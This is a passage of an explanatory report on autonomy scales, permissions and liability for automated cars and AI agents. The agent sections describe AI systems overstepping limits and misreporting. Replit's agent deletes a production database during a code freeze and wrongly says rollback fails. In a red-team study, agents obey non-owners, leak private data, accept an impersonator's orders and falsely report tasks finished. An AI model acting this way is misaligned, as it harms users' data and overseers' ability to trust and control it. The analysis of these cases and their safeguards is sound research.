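The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, which would still be nearly $130 million.

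Business groups dispute the finding of a defect. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs said the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause more needless stops.

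The last point is the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms that Inagaki and Sheridan worked out for emergency braking. It is a fair objection to the third feature but a weak one to the first, because Tesla already knew where it wanted drivers to use Autopilot, and a block would have applied Tesla's own instructions. Even so, a block might not have prevented this crash, since the plaintiffs' experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

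The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla on punitive damages only, argues that Autopilot complied with industry standards, including SAE's. It says a company that follows such standards cannot have shown the extreme disregard for life that punitive damages require. Compliance with an SAE standard that sets safety requirements would be relevant evidence, but *J3016* sets no requirements, so calling a feature level 2 shows only that the maker expected the driver to watch the road.

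### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Tempe and Key Largo, courts and prosecutors determined who was legally responsible after a death had occurred. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, settles much of that question in advance. The government may authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act uses this test instead of SAE's numbered levels.

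The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While an authorised feature is driving, that person commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or otherwise drives unlawfully, but must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must keep the car up to the standard for authorisation, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer of an automated car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

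The Act also deals with the gap that Inagaki and Sheridan found in level 3. An authorised car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, but it must give them enough time and be able to deal safely with a failure to respond. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out, so a user who sleeps through the request may be prosecuted for what happens next, even though the car must be able to manage without them.

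The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needed further regulations before it could take effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no private driver has the immunity yet, and no court has tested it.

### Whom people blame when both err

Where a jury divides fault, the result depends partly on how ordinary people assign blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories only the second driver made an error, by wrongly intervening when the main driver was on a safe course. In others both made errors, because the main driver headed for the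 pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. Participants judged how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that national safety rules might therefore be needed.

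The Benavides jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which is hardly a weak reaction. But one verdict can't refute the experiments. Jurors heard weeks of evidence about warnings, design choices and earlier crashes, while the experiments' participants read short scenarios and had nothing at stake.

In later experiments, reported in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du found that people blamed automation and its makers more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a human for an equivalent crash. This conflicts with the even-handed judgements that Awad and colleagues found when only one party erred, but the experiments didn't directly test cases in which both erred.

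In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) studied partly automated cars like the one McGee drove. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This conflicts with the HAVEit engineers' principle that nobody should carry more responsibility than they are able to meet.

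## Proposed autonomy scales for AI agents

Driving has one widely used set of levels, but AI agents have many competing sets, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. Suppose a company's coding agent may edit any file in a project without asking but needs a person's approval to deploy the software (put it into live use). Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would describe this arrangement differently because their levels are based on different things.

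### Scales that borrow from the driving levels

Lassiter and Bent tabulate four autonomy scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents. They trace only one, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, to SAE's driving levels. The others come from Morris and colleagues, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is the first of the four proposals compared here. The OECD's scale goes from a system that only recommends, to one that needs approval, to one that acts unless a human stops it, to one that acts with no human involvement. The middle two are much like levels on the 1978 scale.

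Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, at least three others borrow from the levels of driving automation. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends those levels to artificial agents in general. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts them to software that manages and analyses data, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts them to a company's information systems.

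SAE levels cover only driving, and a car in trouble can usually stop, whereas AI agents do many kinds of work and may leave a job half done if they stop. *The AAM/5C Model* therefore replaces the car's safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. This can undo a wrong change to a database, but it can't recall a payment or an email that someone has already read.

On Mirsky's scale, a level 3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2 because they could not do this reliably, although they could send emails, run commands on a computer and manage files. Their low level reflects a missing ability, so a reader who took it as a measure of permission would wrongly conclude that they were allowed to do very little.

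### Levels defined by the user's role

Researchers in robotics commonly define autonomy as the ability to operate without a human for a long period. Feng and colleagues start from that definition but drop the requirement of a long period, defining autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement.

They separate autonomy from capability, meaning how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends largely on the tools it can use. An agent with only a calculator has little agency but could process figures all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools might consult its user before every step. A developer can therefore build an agent with the same model and tools to work at any of five levels of autonomy.

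They illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on demand | Plans the work and decides on every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does a share of the work | Edits the plan and the results, and can take over at any time |
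| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only when blocked or before consequential actions | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses, and can choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

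The level of automation rises from L1 to L3, as the agent takes over the planning and then most of the work. From L3 to L5 the agent does almost the same work, but at L3 it has to consult the user, at L4 it has to ask only before certain actions, and at L5 it can carry on without asking. The upper levels therefore rank authority, as the upper rows of the 1978 scale do.

An L1 agent may suggest an action but needs approval to carry it out, while an L4 agent needs approval only for consequential actions. How much the two levels differ depends on which actions count as consequential, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could tell. If a developer counts only payments, an L4 agent might delete a customer database without asking.

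The user's ability to override the agent also shrinks as autonomy rises. An L2 user can take over the work and correct it, but an L5 user can only shut the agent down, which may leave its mistakes in place, as the cut-out switches did on the 737 MAX. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and for tasks so complex that a user's help would make the result worse.

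Their method for measuring the level makes it depend on capability again. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a standby user offers the help typical of L4, such as approvals, then the help typical of L3, and so on until the agent reaches the target. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks alone and 95% with approvals. With no change to its design, it is at L5 if the target is 75% and at L4 if the target is 90%.

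This test measures the least help an agent needs, which reflects its ability rather than how much freedom it has. A developer might build a very capable agent to ask for approval before every deployment, but it would still score L5 on a benchmark that includes no deployments.

### Permission beside capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each agent two ratings in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil. The *Autonomous Capability Level*, C1 to C5, describes what the agent is technically able to do. The *Allowed Autonomy Level*, A1 to A5, describes what the organisation lets it do. The paper compares this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a task and still need a manager's approval.

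| Level | Allowed Autonomy: what the agent may do | Where failures come from | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a small task when a person calls it ("hands on") | A single call, which the person who made it can correct | Recognises patterns and returns results when called |
| 2 | Recommend, while people do everything else ("instructions on") | Bad advice that worsens a human decision | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
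| 3 | Carry out several steps under supervision ("eyes on") | Unwanted actions, which supervision and reversibility limit | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define |
| 4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step ("mind on") | Errors in the design or in the stated goal | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Make decisions within policies that people have set ("mind off") | Gaps in governance and accountability | Runs whole operations, monitors them and adapts |

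Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits the level it can be given, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then consider the possible damage, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they consider the next level down. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

The company applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole job, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3, with a supervisor approving consequential repairs, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but is limited to giving advice, at A2, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

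It goes further on accountability than the other three proposals. At A1, the person who called the agent corrects its mistakes. At A2, accountability stays with the person who acts on the advice. At A3, a supervisor has to catch or reverse wrong actions. At A4, nobody watches each step, so most failures trace back to the people who set the goal and its limits. At A5, Zheng and colleagues say accountability rests with the organisation that delegated the decisions.

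This mostly describes who can prevent an error, which is close to causal responsibility. It is less clear about assigned responsibility. A company has to answer to its customers whether it uses an A3 or an A5 agent, and the levels don't determine which employee answers to the company. An engineer at A2 who always followed the system's advice would still be accountable for decisions to which they had contributed nothing by Douer and Meyer's measure.

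The ceiling is doubtful for simple systems. A spam filter is a pattern recogniser, which Zheng and colleagues put at C1, so its highest permitted level would be A1, where it may act only when a person calls it. Yet spam filters sort mail all day without anyone asking, and this is safe enough because the job is narrow and people can retrieve misfiled messages. Zheng and colleagues accept elsewhere that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom within a tight scope, which seems to conflict with their ceiling.

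The two lowest levels are also in a strange order, because an agent at A1 may carry out a small task while an agent at A2 may not act at all. If a reviewer lowered an advisory agent from A2 to A1 because its advice was too risky, the change would, on a literal reading, give the agent permission to act.

### Autonomy crossed with reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, write about public bodies and other regulated users. They adapt the five user roles from Feng and colleagues for autonomy and add five levels of agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect:

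- **L1:** it works only with the text a person supplies.
- **L2:** it uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
- **L3:** it reads outside sources but cannot change them.
- **L4:** it makes changes that people can cheaply undo, such as drafts and pending records.
- **L5:** it makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

An agent can have any combination of autonomy and agency. An agent that monitors new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page has high autonomy and low agency, while one that updates official records only when an official tells it to has high agency and low autonomy.

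Safin and Balta treat reversibility, which limits the damage from a mistake, as a property of the action that doesn't depend on who approves it. A manager's approval makes a wrong payment less likely, but it doesn't make the payment easier to recover. Zheng and colleagues combine approval and reversibility at A3, where an action qualifies if a person approves it, people can reverse it, or another safeguard limits the harm.

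An organisation can make an agent safer without adding approvals. One way is *write staging*, in which the agent writes to a draft and the official record changes only when someone promotes the draft. This lowers the agent's action from L5 to L4. The organisation can also remove or restrict a tool, for example by letting a search tool read only one collection of documents.

Feng and colleagues present autonomy and agency as separate design choices, but Safin and Balta argue that a designer cannot choose them independently. When an agent works with less human involvement, people have fewer chances to correct it, so it should have only as much agency as it can handle alone. Both views can be right, since a developer can build any combination but only some are safe.

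One of their examples tests the definition of reversibility. A public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The designers first considered having an expert check every item, but dropped the check as the sorting became more accurate. The agent now sends most items itself, at autonomy L5, and passes uncertain ones to an expert, at L4. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake. That is reasonable if the harm is a delay, but if the document contains private medical details, the wrong department has already read them and nobody can undo that. An action may be reversible with respect to one harm and irreversible with respect to another.

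The agency levels also leave out size, so a payment of five dollars and one of five million are both L5.

### Levels within a larger record of authority

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that keeps recalculating what an agent may do. In its trading version, the agent's autonomy has five levels:

- **A0:** it only observes.
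- **A1:** it analyses, recommends and proposes, but cannot cause any effect itself.
- **A2:** it acts only after a human or an equivalent outside check approves.
- **A3:** it acts by itself within set limits.
- **A4:** it also delegates limited authority to other agents.

Shajari defines the level independently of permission to act. Two agents may both have permission to place orders, but the one at A2 waits for a person and the one at A3 doesn't. In this report, an agent's authority includes both its permission to act and whether it must wait for a person.

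The autonomy level is one of eleven entries in an agent's record. The others cover permitted actions, resources, scope, limits on value and risk, delegation, approvals, environments (such as simulated or live trading), operating constraints, obligations and how long the permission lasts. Some entries overlap with the level. The approval entry might require a human for any order above $20,000, so an agent at A3 would still have to ask before placing a $25,000 order. The delegation entry repeats part of the definition of A4.

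The record can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose a company tested a trading agent only in calm markets. When prices swing wildly, the test results no longer apply, and the system might cut the agent's limits or require approval for each order. Each such change gets a new serial number. If the agent queued an order under number 41 and the number is now 42, the system rejects the order and the agent has to request authorisation again.

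Shajari does not present the five levels as universal. The tests behind the paper's claims used a simulated broker and came from the same project as the system. They show that the software follows its rules in trading scenarios, but not that the levels would suit other kinds of work.

### One coding agent on four scales

The coding agent edits freely and asks before deploying. The table shows where it falls on each scale. Placing it on Shajari's scale requires extending levels written for trading to cover software.

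| Proposal | Editing files | Deploying | The agent as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | No user involvement, as at L5 | User approves, as at L4 | L4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3, because people can reverse the edits | A3, because a person approves | A3, with a capability of C3 or C4 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy L5, agency L4 | Autonomy L4, and agency L5 if deployment is hard to undo | A pair of levels for each step |
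| Shajari | A3 | A2 | A3, with an approval rule for deployment |

On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the agent fits L4 best, but it also fits part of L2. If it works in files that the user can open, the user can change its work or take over at any moment. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues put GitHub's coding agent at L3 and Devin and SWE-agent at L4. A single level doesn't show whether the user can take over.

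Zheng and colleagues' example of a reversible action is a software change saved in a version-control system, which keeps earlier versions, so the coding agent fits A3 well. Its capability rating depends on the software behind it. Zheng and colleagues rate some coding tools C3 and advanced ones C4.

A single change to the arrangement can raise an agent's level on one scale and leave it unchanged on another. Suppose the company drops the approval for deployment but adds a button that restores the previous version at once. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent moves from L4 towards L5 because the user no longer approves anything. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, it stays at A3, provided that someone still supervises it, because reversibility can take the place of approval. On Safin and Balta's scales, deployment rises to L5 in autonomy and falls to L4 in agency. On Shajari's scale, the agent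 goes from A2 to A3.

None of these labels would change if the agent ran for three weeks instead of twenty minutes. Feng and colleagues mention "extended time horizons" at L3 and L5, and Zheng and colleagues include running for extended periods in their highest capability level, but none of the scales gives a number of hours or steps. Shajari's record comes closest, with limits on how long a permission lasts and how many orders an agent may place in a period. These limits are useful, but they don't show how long the agent works, since an agent with a one-month permission might work for a month or for a minute.

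The labels also do not settle who is accountable for harm. Suppose the agent deploys a faulty change, and customers cannot make payments for an afternoon. The approver may have seen only a summary of the change. The company chose the agent, and another firm built it. Safin and Balta say that the autonomy levels determine who is accountable for decisions, but their descriptions specify only who commands, reviews or approves. An approver's duty might be to check the whole change, or only to confirm that it is a good time to deploy. Shajari treats accountability as a separate matter for the organisation, and proposes linked records of evidence, permissions and outcomes. Such records would help investigators identify who authorised the deployment, but the company would still have to decide beforehand whose job it was to prevent the fault.

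### The case for a single number

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level, which people and other agents could read. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. Testers could use the certified level to decide what to examine, such as long-term planning at L4 and L5, or the agent's judgement about when to ask for help at L2 and L3. Developers could also use it to choose agents that work well together, since a team made up entirely of L1 agents would only wait for instructions.

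Zheng and colleagues favor having few levels because lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to apply them, and people may ignore a complicated scheme or apply it inconsistently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five user roles to assess risk, cites the driving levels as proof that such a scale can support regulation and industry practice.

These are good reasons for a short label, but people may infer too much from it. Suppose a certificate puts the coding agent at L4. A buyer learns that the agent asks a user before some actions, but not which ones. The user may also be another AI agent, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the request, human or AI. If that agent ordered the software and approved its deployment, the certificate would be accurate although no human had approved anything.

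The gap between levels can also be misleading, because a higher level may bring hardly any more risk, especially if users approve without reading. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval has similar risks to an L5 agent that earns it alone. They use this to argue for looking more closely at how agents complete tasks.

A higher autonomy level can go with less risk. Feng and colleagues place Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, at L5, and OpenAI's Operator, which used real websites on a person's behalf, at L2. *TrustX* calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. Applying that rule to the level alone would put stricter controls on Voyager than on Operator, which could fill in a real order. The rule works better if reviewers also consider reach, as Safin and Balta do.

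One agent may also need several autonomy ratings. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released AI model, assesses how independently AI can work on different parts of AI development. It rates experiments and deployment at L4 and the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at L2. An overall rating of L3 would have been wrong for all of these tasks, and the report concludes that each task should be rated separately.

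The most general objection to a single scale is that some sets of permissions cannot be ranked against each other. Shajari ranks one set above another only if it is at least as permissive in every respect. Suppose agent X may edit every file but needs approval to deploy, while agent Y may edit only the documentation but can deploy without asking. Each can do something the other can't, so neither ranks above the other. A single scale has to give them either the same number, which hides the difference, or different numbers, which suggests that one has all the other's freedom and more. Miller's three dimensions led to the same problem. Adding levels would not help, because the two agents' permissions differ in kind, not in amount.

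Rating an agent on several measures helps only if people keep the scores separate. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses four measures: how independently the agent forms beliefs, how much it acts outside human approval, how far its objective departs from the human's, and how much it deals with other agents unsupervised. Part of the paper's analysis multiplies the first two. An agent that scores 0.2 for beliefs and 0.9 for acting outside approval gets 0.18, the same as one that scores 0.6 and 0.3. The product may suit the paper's mathematics, but it doesn't show which agent usually acts without approval, and a manager would want to know that.

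*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, rates each agent's level of autonomy by the user's role. It separately records which actions need approval, whether users can revoke that approval, and how they can monitor and stop the agent.

An autonomy level is easiest to defend when it sets a limit on one function. A tester can try to break the claim "this agent never deploys without a human's approval", whereas "this agent is at most L4" depends on what counts as consequential and who counts as a user. Even a narrow limit needs an expiry date or a list of conditions. A certificate that lapses only when the developer changes the agent's tools would have stayed valid for Shajari's trading agent when the market became unstable, because the agent had not changed.

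## AI agents in use: permissions, running time and liability

A developer may design an agent to work alone for hours, but its users decide how long to let it do so and what it can do without their approval. Coding agents provide the best evidence of these choices, because the companies that operate them can record every run, approval and interruption.

### How long agents run

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic calls this a turn. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell slightly while the number of users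 doubled.

The threshold rose smoothly, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic therefore thinks that better models were not the only cause, and that some users were also learning to trust the agent with longer jobs. That is plausible, but the product was also improving and its users were changing, and Anthropic could not separate these effects.

Clock time is also a rough measure, because a faster model shortens a turn even when the user hands over the same work. Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each request led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Requests from people who knew little about the task led to about five actions, and requests from experts to about twelve. People made about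 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These shares are estimates, because a model sorted the decisions by reading the transcripts.

OpenAI measures use of its coding agent, Codex, by adding up the time that a person's agents were active in a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Agents belonging to the top 1% of employees ran for about 71 hours a day or more. One person can run several agents at once, and 71 hours a day equals about three agents working around the clock. Each agent may have worked only briefly, and the total includes time when the person was watching.

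Someone running five agents at once cannot watch them all, so each may go longer without attention than a single agent that works for the same length of time. More than a quarter of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents working at once at some point in one week in June, while about two-thirds of users in other organisations never had more than one.

### Why task length is not running time

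People often cite a different number as evidence that agents are becoming more autonomous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, the estimate was nearly five hours.

The five-hour estimate measures the model's ability, or how hard a task it can manage, not how long it worked. The model might have finished such a task in 20 minutes. The length of run that a user allows measures autonomy. A very capable agent may still stop every minute because its user wants to approve each command.

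| Measurement | What it counts | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | Hours a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half of the time | Ability |
| Length of a turn | Time the agent works before it stops or someone stops it | Autonomy |
| Actions per request | Steps the agent takes between one human message and the next | Autonomy |
| Size of the tasks people request | Hours a skilled person would need for the work handed over | How much work people try to delegate |
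| Share of sessions with automatic approval | How often people let the agent act without asking | Authority |

Anthropic compared METR's five hours with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns and concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. It acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the model runs. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work that nobody will check. Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence: between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people could intervene less without worse results, but not how much less.

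The size of a requested task does not show how autonomous an agent is, because the user may correct it many times along the way. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people in the company's research teams had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

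The need for help has since fallen. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages combine ability and autonomy, because a task counts only if the agent succeeded and nobody stepped in. A researcher who interrupts out of habit lowers the figure even if the agent would have finished. OpenAI's estimated success rate also varied with the work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

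### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code used to ask the user before each action by default. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

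Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In Miller's terms, the agent moves from approval to override authority, even if it works for no longer than before. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, in about a third of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

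The agent also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval.

Asking for approval protects users only if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. The 97% does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

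Anthropic collected more direct evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they did coding work, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with the idea that frequent requests teach people to click "yes".

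A quarter of interactive sessions already began with approval requests switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team customers. The agent now carries out any action the check doesn't block, without asking the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, but users who insist can leave this mode or run the command themselves. Users therefore keep final authority, while software does most of the reviewing.

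Outside Claude Code, Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, though the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower on complex work (67% of actions) than on the simplest tasks (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions, and the figure does not measure how many of them a person had checked.

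### The deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

The agent had therefore lost its authority to change anything, but it still had access. Its credentials, the keys used to log in to the database, still allowed it to delete live data. A database checks credentials, and announcing a freeze in a conversation does not change them. The travel assistant in the simplest example would be in the same position if the traveller said "don't buy anything today" but left it able to use the company card.

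The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

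Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable", said that it should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. But a refund only returns what a customer paid for the tool. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and no court had to decide who would have paid for the loss if he had not.

The company announced several changes, which act on different parts of the problem:

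- **Separate databases:** Replit began to separate the development database, where the agent works, from the production one automatically. This takes away the agent's access to live data.
- **Better rollback:** users can undo more of the damage when something does go wrong.
- **A planning-only mode:** the agent can discuss changes without making them, which limits it to Miller's "recommend" grade.
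- **A freeze that holds:** Masad also promised to deal with the complaint that the agent had ignored the freeze.

Masad said that separating the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically". Separation is a stronger safeguard than an instruction because it works even if the agent fails to follow instructions. It would not help with an agent whose job is to change live data, because that agent needs the access. It also does not make the agent more likely to follow instructions, and Lemkin's complaint, quoted by The Stack, was that nobody could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders".

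### Whose instructions count

Replit's agent disregarded the person it was working for, but an agent can also go wrong by obeying somebody else. *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, tested this with six agents that ran on their own virtual machines for two weeks. Each had an email account, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service where people and other agents could message it. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

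The study distinguishes three parties. The *owner* sets up an agent, controls its machine and can change or withdraw its permissions. The *provider* supplies the underlying AI model, which was Claude Opus 4.6 for two agents and the openly available Kimi K2.5 for the other four. A *non-owner* is anyone else who writes to the agent. A non-owner has no authority over the agent, but the agents' machines did little to enforce this, and a non-owner who persuaded an agent to do something faced no other barrier. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own instruction files.

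Several of the eleven main cases turned on this weakness:

- **Obeying non-owners:** agents carried out many requests from people who were not their owners, including running commands and handing over email records that had nothing to do with the person asking.
- **Disclosing private data:** an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email. Asked to forward the whole email, it did so, with the number still in it.
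- **Impersonating the owner:** a researcher took the owner's display name on Discord. In the channel they had been using, the agent noticed that the account was different. In a new private channel it accepted the name, and followed instructions to delete its own memory files.

In another case, an agent trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

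The impersonation shows most clearly why a check outside the AI model was needed. Each Discord account has a permanent identifier and a name that the user can change. If a separate program had compared the sender's identifier with the owner's before passing on any order to delete files, the false name would not have mattered. As with Replit's databases, such a check does not depend on how the agent interprets a message.

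The agents also had much less autonomy than their set-up suggests. They ran day and night, and a program prompted them every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention, but they rarely pursued goals of their own. People prompted most of what they did. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one of them to act independently, and software faults stopped many scheduled tasks from starting. The harm came from wide access combined with poor judgement about whom to obey, and a limit on unattended running time would have prevented little of it.

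The researchers were looking for failures, and one successful attempt is enough to show that a weakness exists. Their results cannot show how often ordinary outsiders would succeed. Agents did refuse to help forge emails and rejected some attempts at manipulation. Newer models may resist more of these tricks, but if an agent can run any command, its safety still depends on resisting every one of them.

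*Agents of Chaos* uses "responsibility" only for people and institutions, never for the agents, but several parties could be responsible for the same action. If an agent forwards a private email to a stranger who asked for it, the stranger, the owner who gave the agent access to the mailbox, and the provider that trained the model may each have helped cause the disclosure. Which of them must pay for it is a legal question.

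### A chatbot's wrong answer

One of the first rulings on this was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in Canada. The case concerned an answer that a chatbot on the airline's website gave in 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that claims could not be made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused to pay the difference.

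Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

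The ruling makes the company that offers the chatbot answerable to the customer, regardless of the chatbot's independence. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, though, and this chatbot only gave information. It took no action towards a goal, so it was not an AI agent in the sense used here. Still, if a company is liable for what its chatbot says about a refund, it is hard to see why it should not be liable when an agent issues the wrong ticket. The tribunal did not decide whether the company could recover the money from the firm that built the software.

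### California's rule on autonomous AI

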